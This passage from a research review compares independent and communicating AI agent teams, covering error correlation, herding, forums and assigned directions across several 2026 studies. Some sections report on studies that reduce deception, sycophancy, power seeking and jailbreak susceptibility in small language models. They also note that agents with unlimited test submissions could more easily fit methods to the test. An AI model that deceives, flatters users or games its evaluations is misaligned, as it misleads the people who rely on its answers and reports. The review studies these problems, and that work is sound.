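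*rs*² + (1 − *r*)*s*²/*n* = *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

However many agents the team adds, this never falls below *rs*². The table gives the variance as a share of one agent's:

| Agents | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

By the same arithmetic as for overlapping forum posts, at a correlation of 0.5, two agents are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones and nine are equivalent to 1.8. Going from two agents to nine reduces the typical error (the square root of the variance) by only 14%.

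The loss is smaller if the team keeps its best result instead of averaging. Suppose the agents' final scores follow a bell curve and the evaluator reliably identifies the highest. The best agent's expected lead over the average one is then √(1 − *r*) times its value for independent scores. At *r* = 0.5, the best of nine agents leads by 1.05 standard deviations, compared with 1.49 for nine independent agents and about 1.03 for four. With only two agents at the same *r*, the lead is 0.40. Nine similar agents can therefore still be well worth running in a search, even when their agreement is weak evidence.

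*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured correlations of this kind. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. It would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so the models may have shared a defensible reading of some of these pairs. Still, their agreement would have misled anyone who took it as confirmation.

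### Different histories, roles and model families

Developers could try to restore variety by making the agents less alike. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on Claude. There is little direct evidence on how much having different backgrounds helps. These differences may also be hard to preserve on a forum, since variety can fall once agents read one another's solutions.

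There is more evidence on roles, and their effect depends on what they change. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, assigning agents jobs such as programming or artistic direction made little difference to the results, but those roles divided the work and weren't meant to produce different ideas.

Deng and colleagues used personas to vary each agent's starting point. They asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas each, and counted how many combinations of purpose, psychological need and product type each group covered. People covered 208 and the model 89. Giving each session the persona of a well-known fitness entrepreneur raised the model's total to 164. Randomly chosen ordinary personas, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, raised it to 208, the same as people.

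With personas, however, the model repeated itself more within each session. Asking it to draft short titles, revise them to be more different and then write out the ideas reduced this repetition. Together, the two methods produced more variety than people did. Lack of variety may be a growing problem, though. Without personas, first ideas from the newer GPT-5.6 Sol covered about half as many categories as those from GPT-4o.

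Other studies found smaller benefits. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that personas and added constraints made AI product ideas more diverse, but that ideas from people working without AI were still the most diverse. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding measure of variety nearly tripled, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Some of the increase in the embedding measure may have come from rewording the same ideas.

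It is also unclear whether a persona that helps with fitness products would help with training a classifier. In the closest test, Alizadeh and colleagues told each of two agents that it believed immigration weakens support for social policy. Both agents appeared to change their methods somewhat, though no single change was statistically clear after 20 runs, and their average estimates barely changed.

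Mixing model families may not solve this problem, since Kohli's nine judges already came from seven families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the models a developer would most want on a research team may be the least independent.

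The choice of models still matters. Correlations between pairs of Kohli's judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so the least similar pair was equivalent to 1.7 independent judges and the most similar pair to 1.2. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, replacing some Codex runs with Claude Code runs would have made a team more varied, because a Codex analysis and a Claude Code analysis were less alike than two Codex analyses. Adding Codex to a team of Claude Code agents would have made it less varied.

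## Controlled comparisons of communicating and independent agents

A team that mixes model families may start with more varied ideas than a team of copies of one model, then lose that variety once the agents read one another's work. To test this, researchers have to compare each kind of team with the same agents working independently.

### Mixed teams that revise each other's solutions

*The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) compared communicating and independent agents on 11 optimization tasks, such as packing circles into a square and planning a short route through 100 cities. A program scored every answer from 0 (trivial) to 1 (the best known). Some teams were copies of one model, and others mixed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

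The agents worked together in four ways. In a chain, each agent revised the previous agent's solution. In a critique loop, one agent proposed a solution, another reviewed it and a third rewrote it. In a debate, two agents proposed solutions and criticized each other's, and a synthesizer merged them. In the fourth arrangement, three agents made proposals without seeing each other's work, and another agent combined them.

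The table shows the average gain across eight tasks over the same agents working separately. The last two columns leave out the Erdős task and were calculated from the published results for each task.

| Arrangement | Same model | Mixed models | Same model, no Erdős | Mixed models, no Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | +0.051 | −0.024 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Critique loop | +0.044 | −0.035 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
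| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Separate proposals, then combined | +0.012 | +0.016 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

Over all eight tasks, communication slightly helped teams of copies of one model and hurt mixed teams, unless the agents made their proposals separately. Ann and colleagues call the loss an "interaction tax". No arrangement beat the best single-agent method on average.

Most of this pattern depends on the Erdős task, which asks for a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of itself. In single attempts, GPT-4o always proposed the same constant function, which scored 0.71, far above the other models' averages. A mixed team working separately could do well by submitting GPT-4o's answer, while a team that kept revising could lose it. Without this task, the tax disappears for the critique loop and nearly disappears for the chain. It remains for debate,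 largely because of one other task. Ann and colleagues report that their estimate of how much mixing models helps also depends on Erdős, falling from 0.188 to 0.014 without it.

The evidence that the solutions became more alike is also weaker than it first appears. Ann and colleagues report that the average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 before interaction to 0.229 after it, and they attribute this to agents reading each other's full solutions. But their detailed results show that both figures come from the arrangement with separate proposals, 0.315 without the combining step and 0.229 with it. The combining agent usually copied the best proposal, which would lower the average distance even if the proposers changed nothing. In debates, the average distance was 0.312, almost the same as with no contact.

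Changes within the debates are more suggestive. On a number-theory task, mixed debates reached their best average score in the second round, after the agents had exchanged critiques, and did much worse in the third, while same-model debates kept improving. In the mixed debates, the distance from one round's solution to the next fell by half, from 0.956 to 0.479. Ann and colleagues attribute the lower third-round score to the exchange of full solutions in that round, but their debates end with a synthesizer, so the drop may partly reflect how it merged the two positions.

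Criticism helped when an agent could easily find the fault. When the task was to choose valuable items without exceeding a weight limit, mixed-model debates produced a valid answer in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for same-model debates. Violations were much harder to spot when the task was to find a large set of numbers in which no three are evenly spaced. On that task, mixed-model debates never produced a valid answer, while same-model debates did in 6 of 10 runs.

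Most conditions in the main experiment had only five runs, and all three models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The study is a good reason to test whether communication makes a mixed team lose the benefit of its variety, but it doesn't establish that this happens in general.

### Three networks for discovering equations

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight of Teamwork*, kept the model fixed and varied who could see whose work. Each agent received the names and meanings of some variables and five rows of data, and had to propose an equation that predicts one variable from the others. Five agents worked for ten rounds under one of four arrangements:

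- **Independent:** each agent sees only its own earlier answers.
- **Ring:** each agent also sees the latest answer from one neighbor.
- **Star:** four agents see the answers of a central agent, which sees all of theirs.
- **Complete:** every agent sees the other four agents' answers from the previous round.

Every condition used 50 model calls per problem. The agents exchanged equations and short explanations, but received no scores. At the end, the researchers took the equation that best fit the training data from all those proposed and measured its error on new data. They scored it as

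*Q* = −log₁₀(error),

with the error scaled so that always predicting the average gives a *Q* of about 0. (They also added a tiny constant to the error so that a perfect equation would have a finite score.) An increase of 1 in *Q* means that the error is ten times smaller.

With a small Qwen model on 100 problems, agents connected in a ring scored 0.33 lower than independent agents (95% confidence interval −0.49 to −0.18), which corresponds to roughly double the error. The star scored 0.03 higher and the complete network 0.10 higher, but both intervals included zero, so these networks could have helped or hurt. The ring also did worse than independent agents with GPT-5.6 Terra on 41 of the problems, and the average effects of the other two networks were again unclear.

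Communication reduced variety in every network. Independent agents produced a median of 8.5 distinct equations per problem, compared with 7 in the complete network, 5 in the star and 2 in the ring. One agent working alone for all 50 calls also produced 2. The independent team's variety came from different agents settling on different equations. Individually, the agents did not vary more, since each usually kept repeating one equation.

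The agents in the ring took turns, and each saw its neighbor's newest answer, so one equation could spread through most of the team in a single round. In the complete network, agents saw only answers from the previous round. Shi and colleagues note that their networks differ in timing as well as in connections, so the experiment can't show that having few connections caused the loss of diversity in the ring. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Zollman's simulations, in which a cycle preserved diversity better than a complete network.

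Shi and colleagues found no clear evidence that the ring did badly because it lost variety. They checked whether a team's score fell furthest on the problems where it lost the most distinct equations. The rank correlations were −0.02 for the ring, +0.26 for the star and +0.08 for the complete network. They had decided beforehand to pursue the explanation only if all three were clearly positive. They later ran a follow-up test anyway, which they reported as a departure from their plan, and it did not support the explanation either.

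One possible reason is that counting equations gives bad ones the same weight as good ones. Most of the equations in this study were probably poor, because even with five independent agents, the selected equation did better than always predicting the average on only 19 of the 100 problems. A fall in the number of ideas therefore does not by itself show that communication did harm.

### Why the selection rule changes the ranking

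A team's score depends on the candidates it generates and the method of choosing among them. Suppose a communicating team finds an equation with an error of 0.2 in round 4, then abandons it together, so all five agents propose one with an error of 0.5 in the last round. An independent team's last-round errors are 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and none of its earlier equations had an error below 0.3.

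The communicating team wins by 0.2 to 0.3 if the researchers take the best equation from any round, but the independent team wins by 0.3 to 0.5 if they take the best from the last round. If they take whatever the last agent proposes, the communicating team's error is 0.5, while the independent team's averages 0.68. Variety helps when the selection rule can pick out the best candidate. If the rule ignores quality, agreement helps, provided the agents have agreed on a decent equation.

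Shi and colleagues applied six rules to the same saved equations. Five of them gave these average differences in *Q* from independent agents:

| Rule for choosing the equation | Complete network | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit to training data, any round | +0.10 | −0.33 |
| Best fit to training data, last round | −0.75 | −0.39 |
| Most common equation, last round | −0.78 | −0.38 |
| Most common equation, any round | −0.59 | −0.26 |
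| Last message | +1.22 | +1.61 |

The sixth rule, which penalized complicated equations, gave almost the same results as the first. The complete network therefore looks harmless or clearly harmful depending on whether the researchers search the whole record or only the last round. Choosing the last message is a poor rule in practice, and the large average differences it produces come from a minority of problems, since the median differences are close to zero. With GPT-5.6 Terra, none of the changes between rules was statistically clear.

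For a research team with a reliable evaluator, the best policy is to save every candidate and search all of them at the end, so that a good result isn't lost if the team abandons it. Any comparison between such a team and independent agents also needs to use the same selection rule for both groups.

### A team of five that matched 33 independent agents

Park and colleagues provide the best evidence in favor of communication. One of their tests was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games in which players must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely finishes these games, although newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish them easily.

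Their protocol tries to prevent herding. Each agent first claims a numbered slot by creating a folder that only one agent can create. It writes down its planned approach, reads the plans of the others and changes its own if an agent with a lower number already has the same one. After that, the prompt tells agents to:

- record the score of every attempt, along with the family of methods it belongs to;
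- post findings with evidence, label weak claims as weak and spend some effort trying to disprove the leading idea;
- keep their own approach unless another clearly beats it on a measured and reproduced result, their own is blocked or time is running out;
- keep at least one real difference even after adopting a teammate's approach;
- switch to a structurally different method, preferably one that no active teammate is using, after three attempts without improvement.

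The software enforces only the claiming of slots. The other rules are instructions that agents could ignore.

Teams of five finished 8.0% of the games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. Teams of three finished 4.6%, compared with 1.4% for the best of three independent agents. Park and colleagues calculate that it would take 33 independent agents to match the team of five and 13 to match the team of three.

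These averages cover 25 games, but the larger team finished only four of them. In the table, the estimates for 33 agents apply Park and colleagues' formula to their solo results:

| Game | Best of 5 independent | Best of 33 independent | Team of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| LP85 | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| AR25 | 8% | 52% | 20% |
| SB26 | 8% | 52% | 15% |
| Average over all 25 games | 2.2% | 8.1% | 8.0% |

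LP85 is the most impressive case, because none of 64 solo runs finished it. The figure of 33 is much less certain because it depends heavily on AR25 and SB26, each of which only one solo run in 64 finished. With two solo successes on each game, about 21 independent agents would have matched the team, and with none on either, no number would have been enough.

The teams had advantages besides communication. The software made agents wait for slower teammates, so that a discovery could reach everyone while they still had moves left. The team prompt also contained advice that might help a lone agent, such as changing methods when stuck. But a whole team shared the processors and memory that each solo agent had to itself.

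#### What communication cost

A team of five used about 24 million output tokens, nearly twice as many as five independent agents. But matching the team's success rate by adding more independent agents would take 4.9 times as many tokens as the team used. Matching a team of three would take 3.8 times as many tokens as that team used.

The independent agents were ahead until about 400,000 output tokens per agent, after which the communicating agents did better. Park and colleagues also split one agent's allowance of moves among a team of five. On LP85, this team never got past the first level and did worse than one agent with the whole allowance. But a single agent with five times the usual allowance did not match a full team.

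#### Longer research tasks

Communicating agents also scored higher in longer runs. When Park and colleagues extended the packing task to 72 hours, the best team using Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the best solo run. With Sonnet 4.6, the best team scored 0.910 and the best solo run scored 0.891. Each model had only two team runs.

In another task, agents had 96 hours to write the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. One team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents got its program down to 1,957 bytes. The best program from four independent agents was 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution is 2,461 bytes.

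In this run, the team converged but kept some variety. The four agents began with different methods. When one produced a qualifying program of 5,329 bytes, the other three adopted its architecture within ten minutes, then worked on different parts of it. Much later, one agent's version had fallen behind, at 1,993 bytes compared with the team's best of 1,970. The agent kept its version and combined it with a component from a teammate, which reduced it to 1,959 bytes. The teammate then saved the last two bytes by rearranging some values.

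Wang and colleagues also found that teams of ten did better than the best of ten independent agents on eight of 12 tasks. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that, at equal cost, communicating agents led independent ones by 13% on one task but were slightly behind on another.

Park and colleagues found no benefit from communication on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 practical command-line tasks. Pairs with a shared workspace solved 60.7% of the tasks, compared with 62.4% for the better of two independent agents and 52.5% for a single agent. The gap between the two kinds of pair is only one or two tasks. The selection rule also favored the independent pairs, because they produced two finished workspaces and succeeded if either passed the official test, while a communicating pair had to produce a single one.

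### Why it helps to make progress in steps

Park and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. A task requires *m* improvements in order, and an evaluator confirms each one. An independent agent has to find all of them itself, so the group finishes when its fastest member does. In a communicating team, everyone moves on as soon as any member finds the next improvement.

Suppose agent A would need 1, 5 and 3 hours for three improvements, and agent B would need 4, 2 and 3. Each takes nine hours alone. Together they need six, because A finds the first improvement in one hour, B finds the second in two, and either can find the third in three.

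The model can also represent herding. If five agents crowd into two directions and duplicate each other's work within them, they search no faster than two agents. The next table assumes that an agent needs an hour on average for each improvement, and that its chance of success doesn't depend on how long it has already tried. It gives the average number of hours for five agents to finish:

| Improvements needed | Independent agents | Team searching in five directions | Team searching in two directions | Team searching in one direction |
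|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

When there is only one improvement to find, agents have no partial progress to share, so communication can't help, and any herding makes the team do worse. When there are ten, a team can herd into two directions and still finish before the fastest independent agent. This could explain why both sides of the debate have found evidence. Sharing can help even a team that has lost much of its variety, as long as the work has many steps and the agents can tell when they have completed one.

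The model leaves out the time it takes to read posts, and it assumes that every confirmed improvement is real and useful to everyone. It would also show a smaller benefit from sharing if an early improvement led to a dead end, as on the rugged landscapes that Lazer and Friedman simulated.

### Groups that only talk

In two other studies from 2026, agents discussed ideas without an evaluator. In the first, *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues had groups of agents discuss a topic in AI research and write one proposal per session. Each type of group held 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates an effective number of distinct ideas from how similar the proposals are.

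Leaderless groups of agents playing junior researchers scored 8.08 for the variety of their proposals, while interdisciplinary groups of experts scored 4.65. A language model rated the experts' proposals somewhat better, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88. Expertise alone doesn't explain the difference in variety, since agents playing senior researchers produced more varied proposals than juniors when all the agents discussed as equals.

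Increasing the group size from three agents to seven raised the effective number of ideas only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Discussions started with more variety when the agents wrote down their ideas before reading anyone else's. Splitting the agents into changing subgroups kept critical exchanges going for longer. Both methods had only a modest effect on judged quality.

This is only indirect evidence about a shared forum. The proposals came from separate sessions that could not influence one another, so a low score means that different groups arrived at similar ideas. Within a session, the range of ideas grew over the rounds. The main comparisons were between types of group, and all of the groups communicated.

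In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), three agents talked for up to 1,000 rounds with no topic, roles or goal. They kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote soon stopped moving further from its starting point. Online discussions among people on matched topics covered a wider range of ideas.

None of 13 kinds of intervention reliably helped, including mixing models, adding agents, changing the prompt and inserting random text every 30 rounds. Making word choice extremely random increased one model's vocabulary about 36-fold but reduced its range of meaning. Training a model to be more diverse made separate conversations differ more, but only because each one broke down into its own repetitive nonsense.

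A single model talking to itself showed much the same leveling off, so contact between agents may not be the cause. The measure could also miss some changes, because a conversation could keep changing while staying equally far from its starting point. A more direct measure of breadth also fell between early and late rounds, but only slightly. Unlike these groups, a research team runs experiments that keep producing results the agents did not write themselves.

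### Why the results differ

The studies differ in models, tasks and methods, so comparing them can't isolate a single cause. But four differences fit the overall pattern.

**Feedback.** The agents in Shi and colleagues' study shared equations without knowing how well each one fit, so they had little basis for choosing between them. Park and colleagues' teams did well where the agents could check their progress as they worked, but gained nothing on Terminal-Bench, where the available tests often check only part of the task. Feedback is not enough on its own, though, since the agents in Ann and colleagues' study also had scores.

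**Budget.** Ann and colleagues limited each run to ten minutes, 200,000 tokens and 25 calls to the evaluator. Shi and colleagues' small model could write at most 25,600 tokens per problem. These budgets are small compared with those in Park and colleagues' games, where teams were still behind at 400,000 output tokens per agent. In the digit task, the team needed about an hour to catch up. The short studies may have ended before communication had time to help.

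**What agents share.** Ann and colleagues suggest that agents should avoid reading full solutions, but this may not apply to every setup. Park and colleagues' agents could read each other's code and often built on it. They also saw scores and evidence, and could decide whether to adopt a teammate's work. In the chains that Ann and colleagues tested, the next agent only had to revise the solution it received.

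The experiments differ in when agents share their ideas. Park and colleagues' agents had to choose different approaches before starting work and were told to switch only for a strong reason. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents that wrote before reading also began with more variety. In the ring, by contrast, every agent except the first saw a neighbor's equation before proposing anything.

The evidence on budget is the strongest of the four because Park and colleagues varied it within one experiment while keeping the model and the game the same. Nobody has done this for feedback by comparing otherwise identical teams with and without scores. Park and colleagues never tested a team without the rules against herding, so how much those rules contributed is also unknown. Their results show that the benefits of sharing can clearly outweigh its drawbacks on long tasks with clear scores. However,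 they did not count how many directions their teams pursued, and a team that did better than independent agents might still have pursued too few.

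## Results from research teams of agents with a shared forum

In their April 2026 study of nine Claude agents, Wen and colleagues counted the directions that a team pursued, but they reported no results for a team without a forum.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model when the only labels come from a less capable one. Researchers study it as a stand-in for the future problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was one with 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The agents could train it on the teacher's labels, which were sometimes wrong, but had no access to the correct answers.

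The evaluator returned a score called the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached the ceiling. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 75% of the time scores 0.75.

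Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. The nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The comparison is loose because the researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked far longer. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, which made it easier to fit a method to the test.

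### Teams with and without assigned directions

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. In the directed team, each agent's prompt suggested a different, deliberately vague starting point. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, gives the examples of using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and reweighting the training data. The undirected team got no suggestions. Both teams could read from and write to the same kind of forum and code store.

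The directed team improved faster and reached a score of 0.97. The undirected team made much less progress but still scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the researchers' score.

Wen and colleagues measured variety by computing the Shannon entropy of the agents' ideas over the eleven families at each step. In the undirected team, entropy fell quickly as the agents gathered in a few families such as self-training, while the directed team stayed spread out. Some of this difference follows from the instructions, since agents with nine different starting points will have high entropy on the first day. The directed team's later spread is more informative, because by then its members had read one another's scores and could download the leading code.

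The undirected team probably missed good methods because its agents converged on similar ideas. Wen and colleagues describe five different methods that scored between 0.62 and 0.93, all far above the researchers' 0.23. One trained the student model on the teacher's most confident labels first and added the rest later. Another kept only the half of the data whose labels were most consistent across examples the student represented as similar.

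The sorting into families is crude because Claude had to assign each idea to only one. The method that scored 0.93 draws on at least four of the eleven families. It searches the student's internal signals for hints about which reply is better, uses those hints to weight the training data, adjusts the model by an evolutionary search, and combines 16 trained copies.

### What two teams can and cannot show

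To learn what the forum did, one would need all four of these teams:

| | No forum | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| No assigned directions | No team | Entropy fell quickly; score a little under 0.7 |
| A different direction for each agent | No team | Agents stayed spread out; score 0.97 |

The study therefore shows what happened when the researchers added directions to a team with a forum. It can't show whether the forum caused agents in the undirected team to crowd around similar ideas. They could also have reached those ideas separately because of something they had in common, or agreed on them for good reasons.

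Common-cause similarity probably explains at least part of the convergence. While developing the system, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. The pool leaned heavily toward certain directions, such as self-training, even though there were no results to share yet. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. Agents that worked from the pool also made much slower progress, partly because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice.

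Even the benefit of the directions has more than one possible explanation. They may have helped by spreading the agents out, but the researchers chose them, so each was also a small hint about where to look. A hint might help an agent whatever its teammates are doing. Giving every agent the whole list of directions, without assigning any, would help separate the two effects.

There was also only one team of each kind, so even if assigned directions made no difference, the directed team would have come out ahead half the time. The uncertainty bands around the entropy curves don't measure variation between teams, because Wen and colleagues calculated them by resampling individual agents as if the nine were independent. Agents that read the same forum are not independent, since one persuasive early post could have moved several of them at once. A second undirected team might have seen no such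 post. Measuring that variation requires running more teams.

### Assigned directions in 21 teams

A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), ran more teams. Each team had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents, and the teams were asked to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong).

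These agents shared their findings by posting each result to a forum with a copy of the code, and a leaderboard ranked all the methods. An agent started every attempt in a fresh session, with only a file of notes on its own past work. It read the leaderboard and a shared survey of earlier research, then wrote a short paper describing a new method. After another copy of Claude approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to the evaluator. Teams worked for up to 48 hours, and most tried between 150 and 220 methods.

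Chen and colleagues tested assigned directions on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests. Seven teams got no human idea, seven got one idea that all five agents shared, and seven got a different idea for each agent. The ideas came from people with experience in AI safety research.

The researchers sorted each method into one of eight families and computed entropy over a moving window of eleven methods. Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits (an effective number of 3.7 families), compared with 1.5 bits (2.8 families) for teams that shared one idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, slightly below the entropy of a window with ten methods in one family and one in another. The extra variety did not improve the results. The teams with no human idea finished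 highest, although the three groups' intervals overlapped throughout.

This result seriously challenges the simplest reading of the April study, that a team only needs different starting points to stay diverse. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. The April directions were vague, so an agent could follow its own for days without running out of things to try. The August ideas were complete proposals, and the prompt allowed an agent to abandon its idea after a fair trial if something else clearly worked better. The August agents also reread the leaderboard at the start of every attempt, which regularly gave them a reason to switch. Or the April team may have been unusual.

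The August teams may also have been right to converge. Around the midpoint of the main jailbreak run, the agents switched to a new main training method after it had begun to score better. A team only following its own early choices would have been less likely to switch.

#### Convergence and the literature

The August teams often settled on the most prominent published approach. On sycophancy, 98% of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one well-known paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Every agent on a team had read the same survey, which four other agents compiled before the work began, so the survey is an obvious common cause of this convergence, in addition to the forum.

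Chen and colleagues found no link between how broadly the agents explored and how well they scored. Averaged over ten runs, entropy stayed near half its maximum and drifted down slightly, while scores kept rising. They also point out that teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run, when they were still exploring. This is weak evidence that exploring caused the gains, since the first improvements to any untrained model tend to be the easiest.

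In two further runs, a language model screened every proposal and rejected any that a researcher could too easily have predicted, to push the agents away from familiar ideas. On sycophancy, the best method closed 34% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 23% without the filter. On power seeking, the best method closed 41% of the gap with or without the filter. When an automated auditor then questioned the trained models in open-ended conversations, the method from the filtered run did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Each behavior had only one filtered run, so the results show at most that leaving the standard approach did not obviously hurt performance on the scored tests.

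### Taking the forum away

Chen and colleagues also ran one team whose members could not see each other's results, which is very close to an independent baseline. The table compares this team's best sycophancy score with those of three other teams after 150 methods each.

| Forum | Literature survey | Internet | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 17.1% |
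| Yes | Saved copy | No | 29.4% |
| Yes | No | No | 20.7% |

The team without a forum scored 6.2 points lower than the standard team. However, a team with a saved survey and no internet access scored 6.1 points higher than the standard team, and there is no good reason to think that losing the internet helps. Each score comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues report that repeated runs of the same condition differ by more than these gaps. The forum may well have helped, but this experiment can't establish that. The comparison also covers only scores, not whether the isolated agents pursued more directions.

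#### Three ways of giving agents access

A forum can also help more or less depending on how agents search it. Wen and colleagues tried three versions while developing their system:

- a remote database that agents searched by keyword;
- a remote database with a tool meant to support more thorough searches;
- a copy of all findings in each agent's own sandbox, where it could browse freely.

The local copy worked best. Agents with the second version still typed short, keyword-like queries, so they found only what they already knew to look for. Browsing let agents come across results they would not have searched for.

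This is some evidence against limiting what agents can read, because the version in which agents saw the most gave the best results. But the finding comes from development logs rather than a full-scale comparison. It also concerns progress, not variety, so agents that browse everything could progress faster and still become more alike.

Wen and colleagues also considered an evolutionary search that automatically favors neglected directions. It can keep a team working on different directions, but the search selects ideas only by their scores. If a training run fails because of a bad setting, the search may drop the whole direction, while an agent that reads the training log can fix the setting and try again.

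### Separating the record from the discussion

Most forums combine a record of results with a place to discuss them. Gao and colleagues tested the two parts separately with AutoScientists, a system with no manager. Its usual team has three analysts, which study past results and propose experiments, and six agents, which run the experiments.

The agents first suggest directions and criticize each other's suggestions. When a majority votes to stop, one analyst writes down who will work on what. Each small team has its own queue of experiments, and all agents can see every result. If a team runs about ten experiments without an improvement, the agents reopen the discussion and may merge, split or close teams.

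The system also has rules to counter crowding. Each team keeps a register of dead ends that lists each rejected change and the reason for rejecting it. An analyst can't propose something in a rejected range without explaining what is different this time. Analysts must also propose two experiments at once, in different directions, and at least one must be bold unless the analyst explains publicly why no bold option exists.

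One task was to improve the training program of a small language model through five-minute experiments. The score is the number of bits the model uses per byte of new text, so lower is better. The original program scored 0.998, and the full system reached 0.9777 in a run of 71 experiments. Without free discussion, agents could still see the best program, the results and the dead ends, but they reached only 0.9814 after 50 experiments.

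The full system had reached 0.9777 by about experiment 45, so the shorter length of the run without discussion does not explain the difference. Two more runs of the full system ended at 0.9795 and 0.9780, both also better than the run without discussion. That run's result after 50 experiments was slightly worse than another full run's result after 27. According to Gao and colleagues, the teams wasted effort by testing the same ranges of settings, an overlap that comments would have revealed. In this case, discussion seems to have reduced duplication.

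The results on the other tasks are less consistent:

| Task | Isolated agents | Shared record, no discussion | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that may disturb the heart (higher is better) | 0.853 | 0.819 | 0.867 |
| Communication between cells (higher is better) | 0.435 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| Drug binding in blood plasma (higher is better) | 0.784 | 0.714 | 0.873 |
| Language model training (lower is better) | 0.9833 | 0.9814 | 0.9777 |

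The full system scored best on every task, but on both drug tasks, agents with a shared record and no discussion did worse than agents that shared nothing. Herding could explain this if a bare list of results drew everyone to the leading program and discussion helped them question it, but so could chance. Three runs of the full system on the heart task scored 0.867, 0.830 and 0.862, a wider spread than the gap between the record-only and isolated agents. Those runs average 0.853, the same as the isolated agents' score, so sharing had no clear benefit on that task.

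The isolated agents' poor result on language model training may also reflect how few experiments each one ran. Six agents split 50 experiments, or about eight each. A single agent that ran all 50 in sequence reached 0.9790, better than both the isolated group and the team without discussion. Splitting a limited number of experiments among agents that can't build on each other's work prevents any of them from getting far. Isolated agents with a full budget each, as in the comparisons by Park and colleagues, could have done much better.

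#### Reorganizing the teams

Gao and colleagues also tested whether it helps to move agents between directions during a run. With teams fixed throughout the run, the score was 0.9833 when the researchers set the teams in advance, 0.9806 when agents formed their own, and 0.9794 when agents started in the same teams as in the successful full run.

Gao and colleagues take the remaining gap between 0.9794 and 0.9777 as a sign that reorganizing helps. However, 0.9794 falls within the range of the three full runs, so this evidence is weak. The larger gap between teams set in advance and teams that agents chose themselves is harder to dismiss, though each kind of team was run only once.

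Adding agents did not reliably help. Teams of two, four and nine reached about the same score on language model training, while a team of 14 did worse, at 0.9821. On a task about how strongly a virus protein binds to human cells, the score fell from 0.874 with two agents to 0.506 with 14. Crowding is one possible reason. Another is that large teams use up their experiments in fewer rounds. In language model training, the team of 14 ran about four rounds and the team of two ran about 26, so the smaller team had many more chances to learn from a result before choosing the next experiment.

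#### Starting from an already improved program

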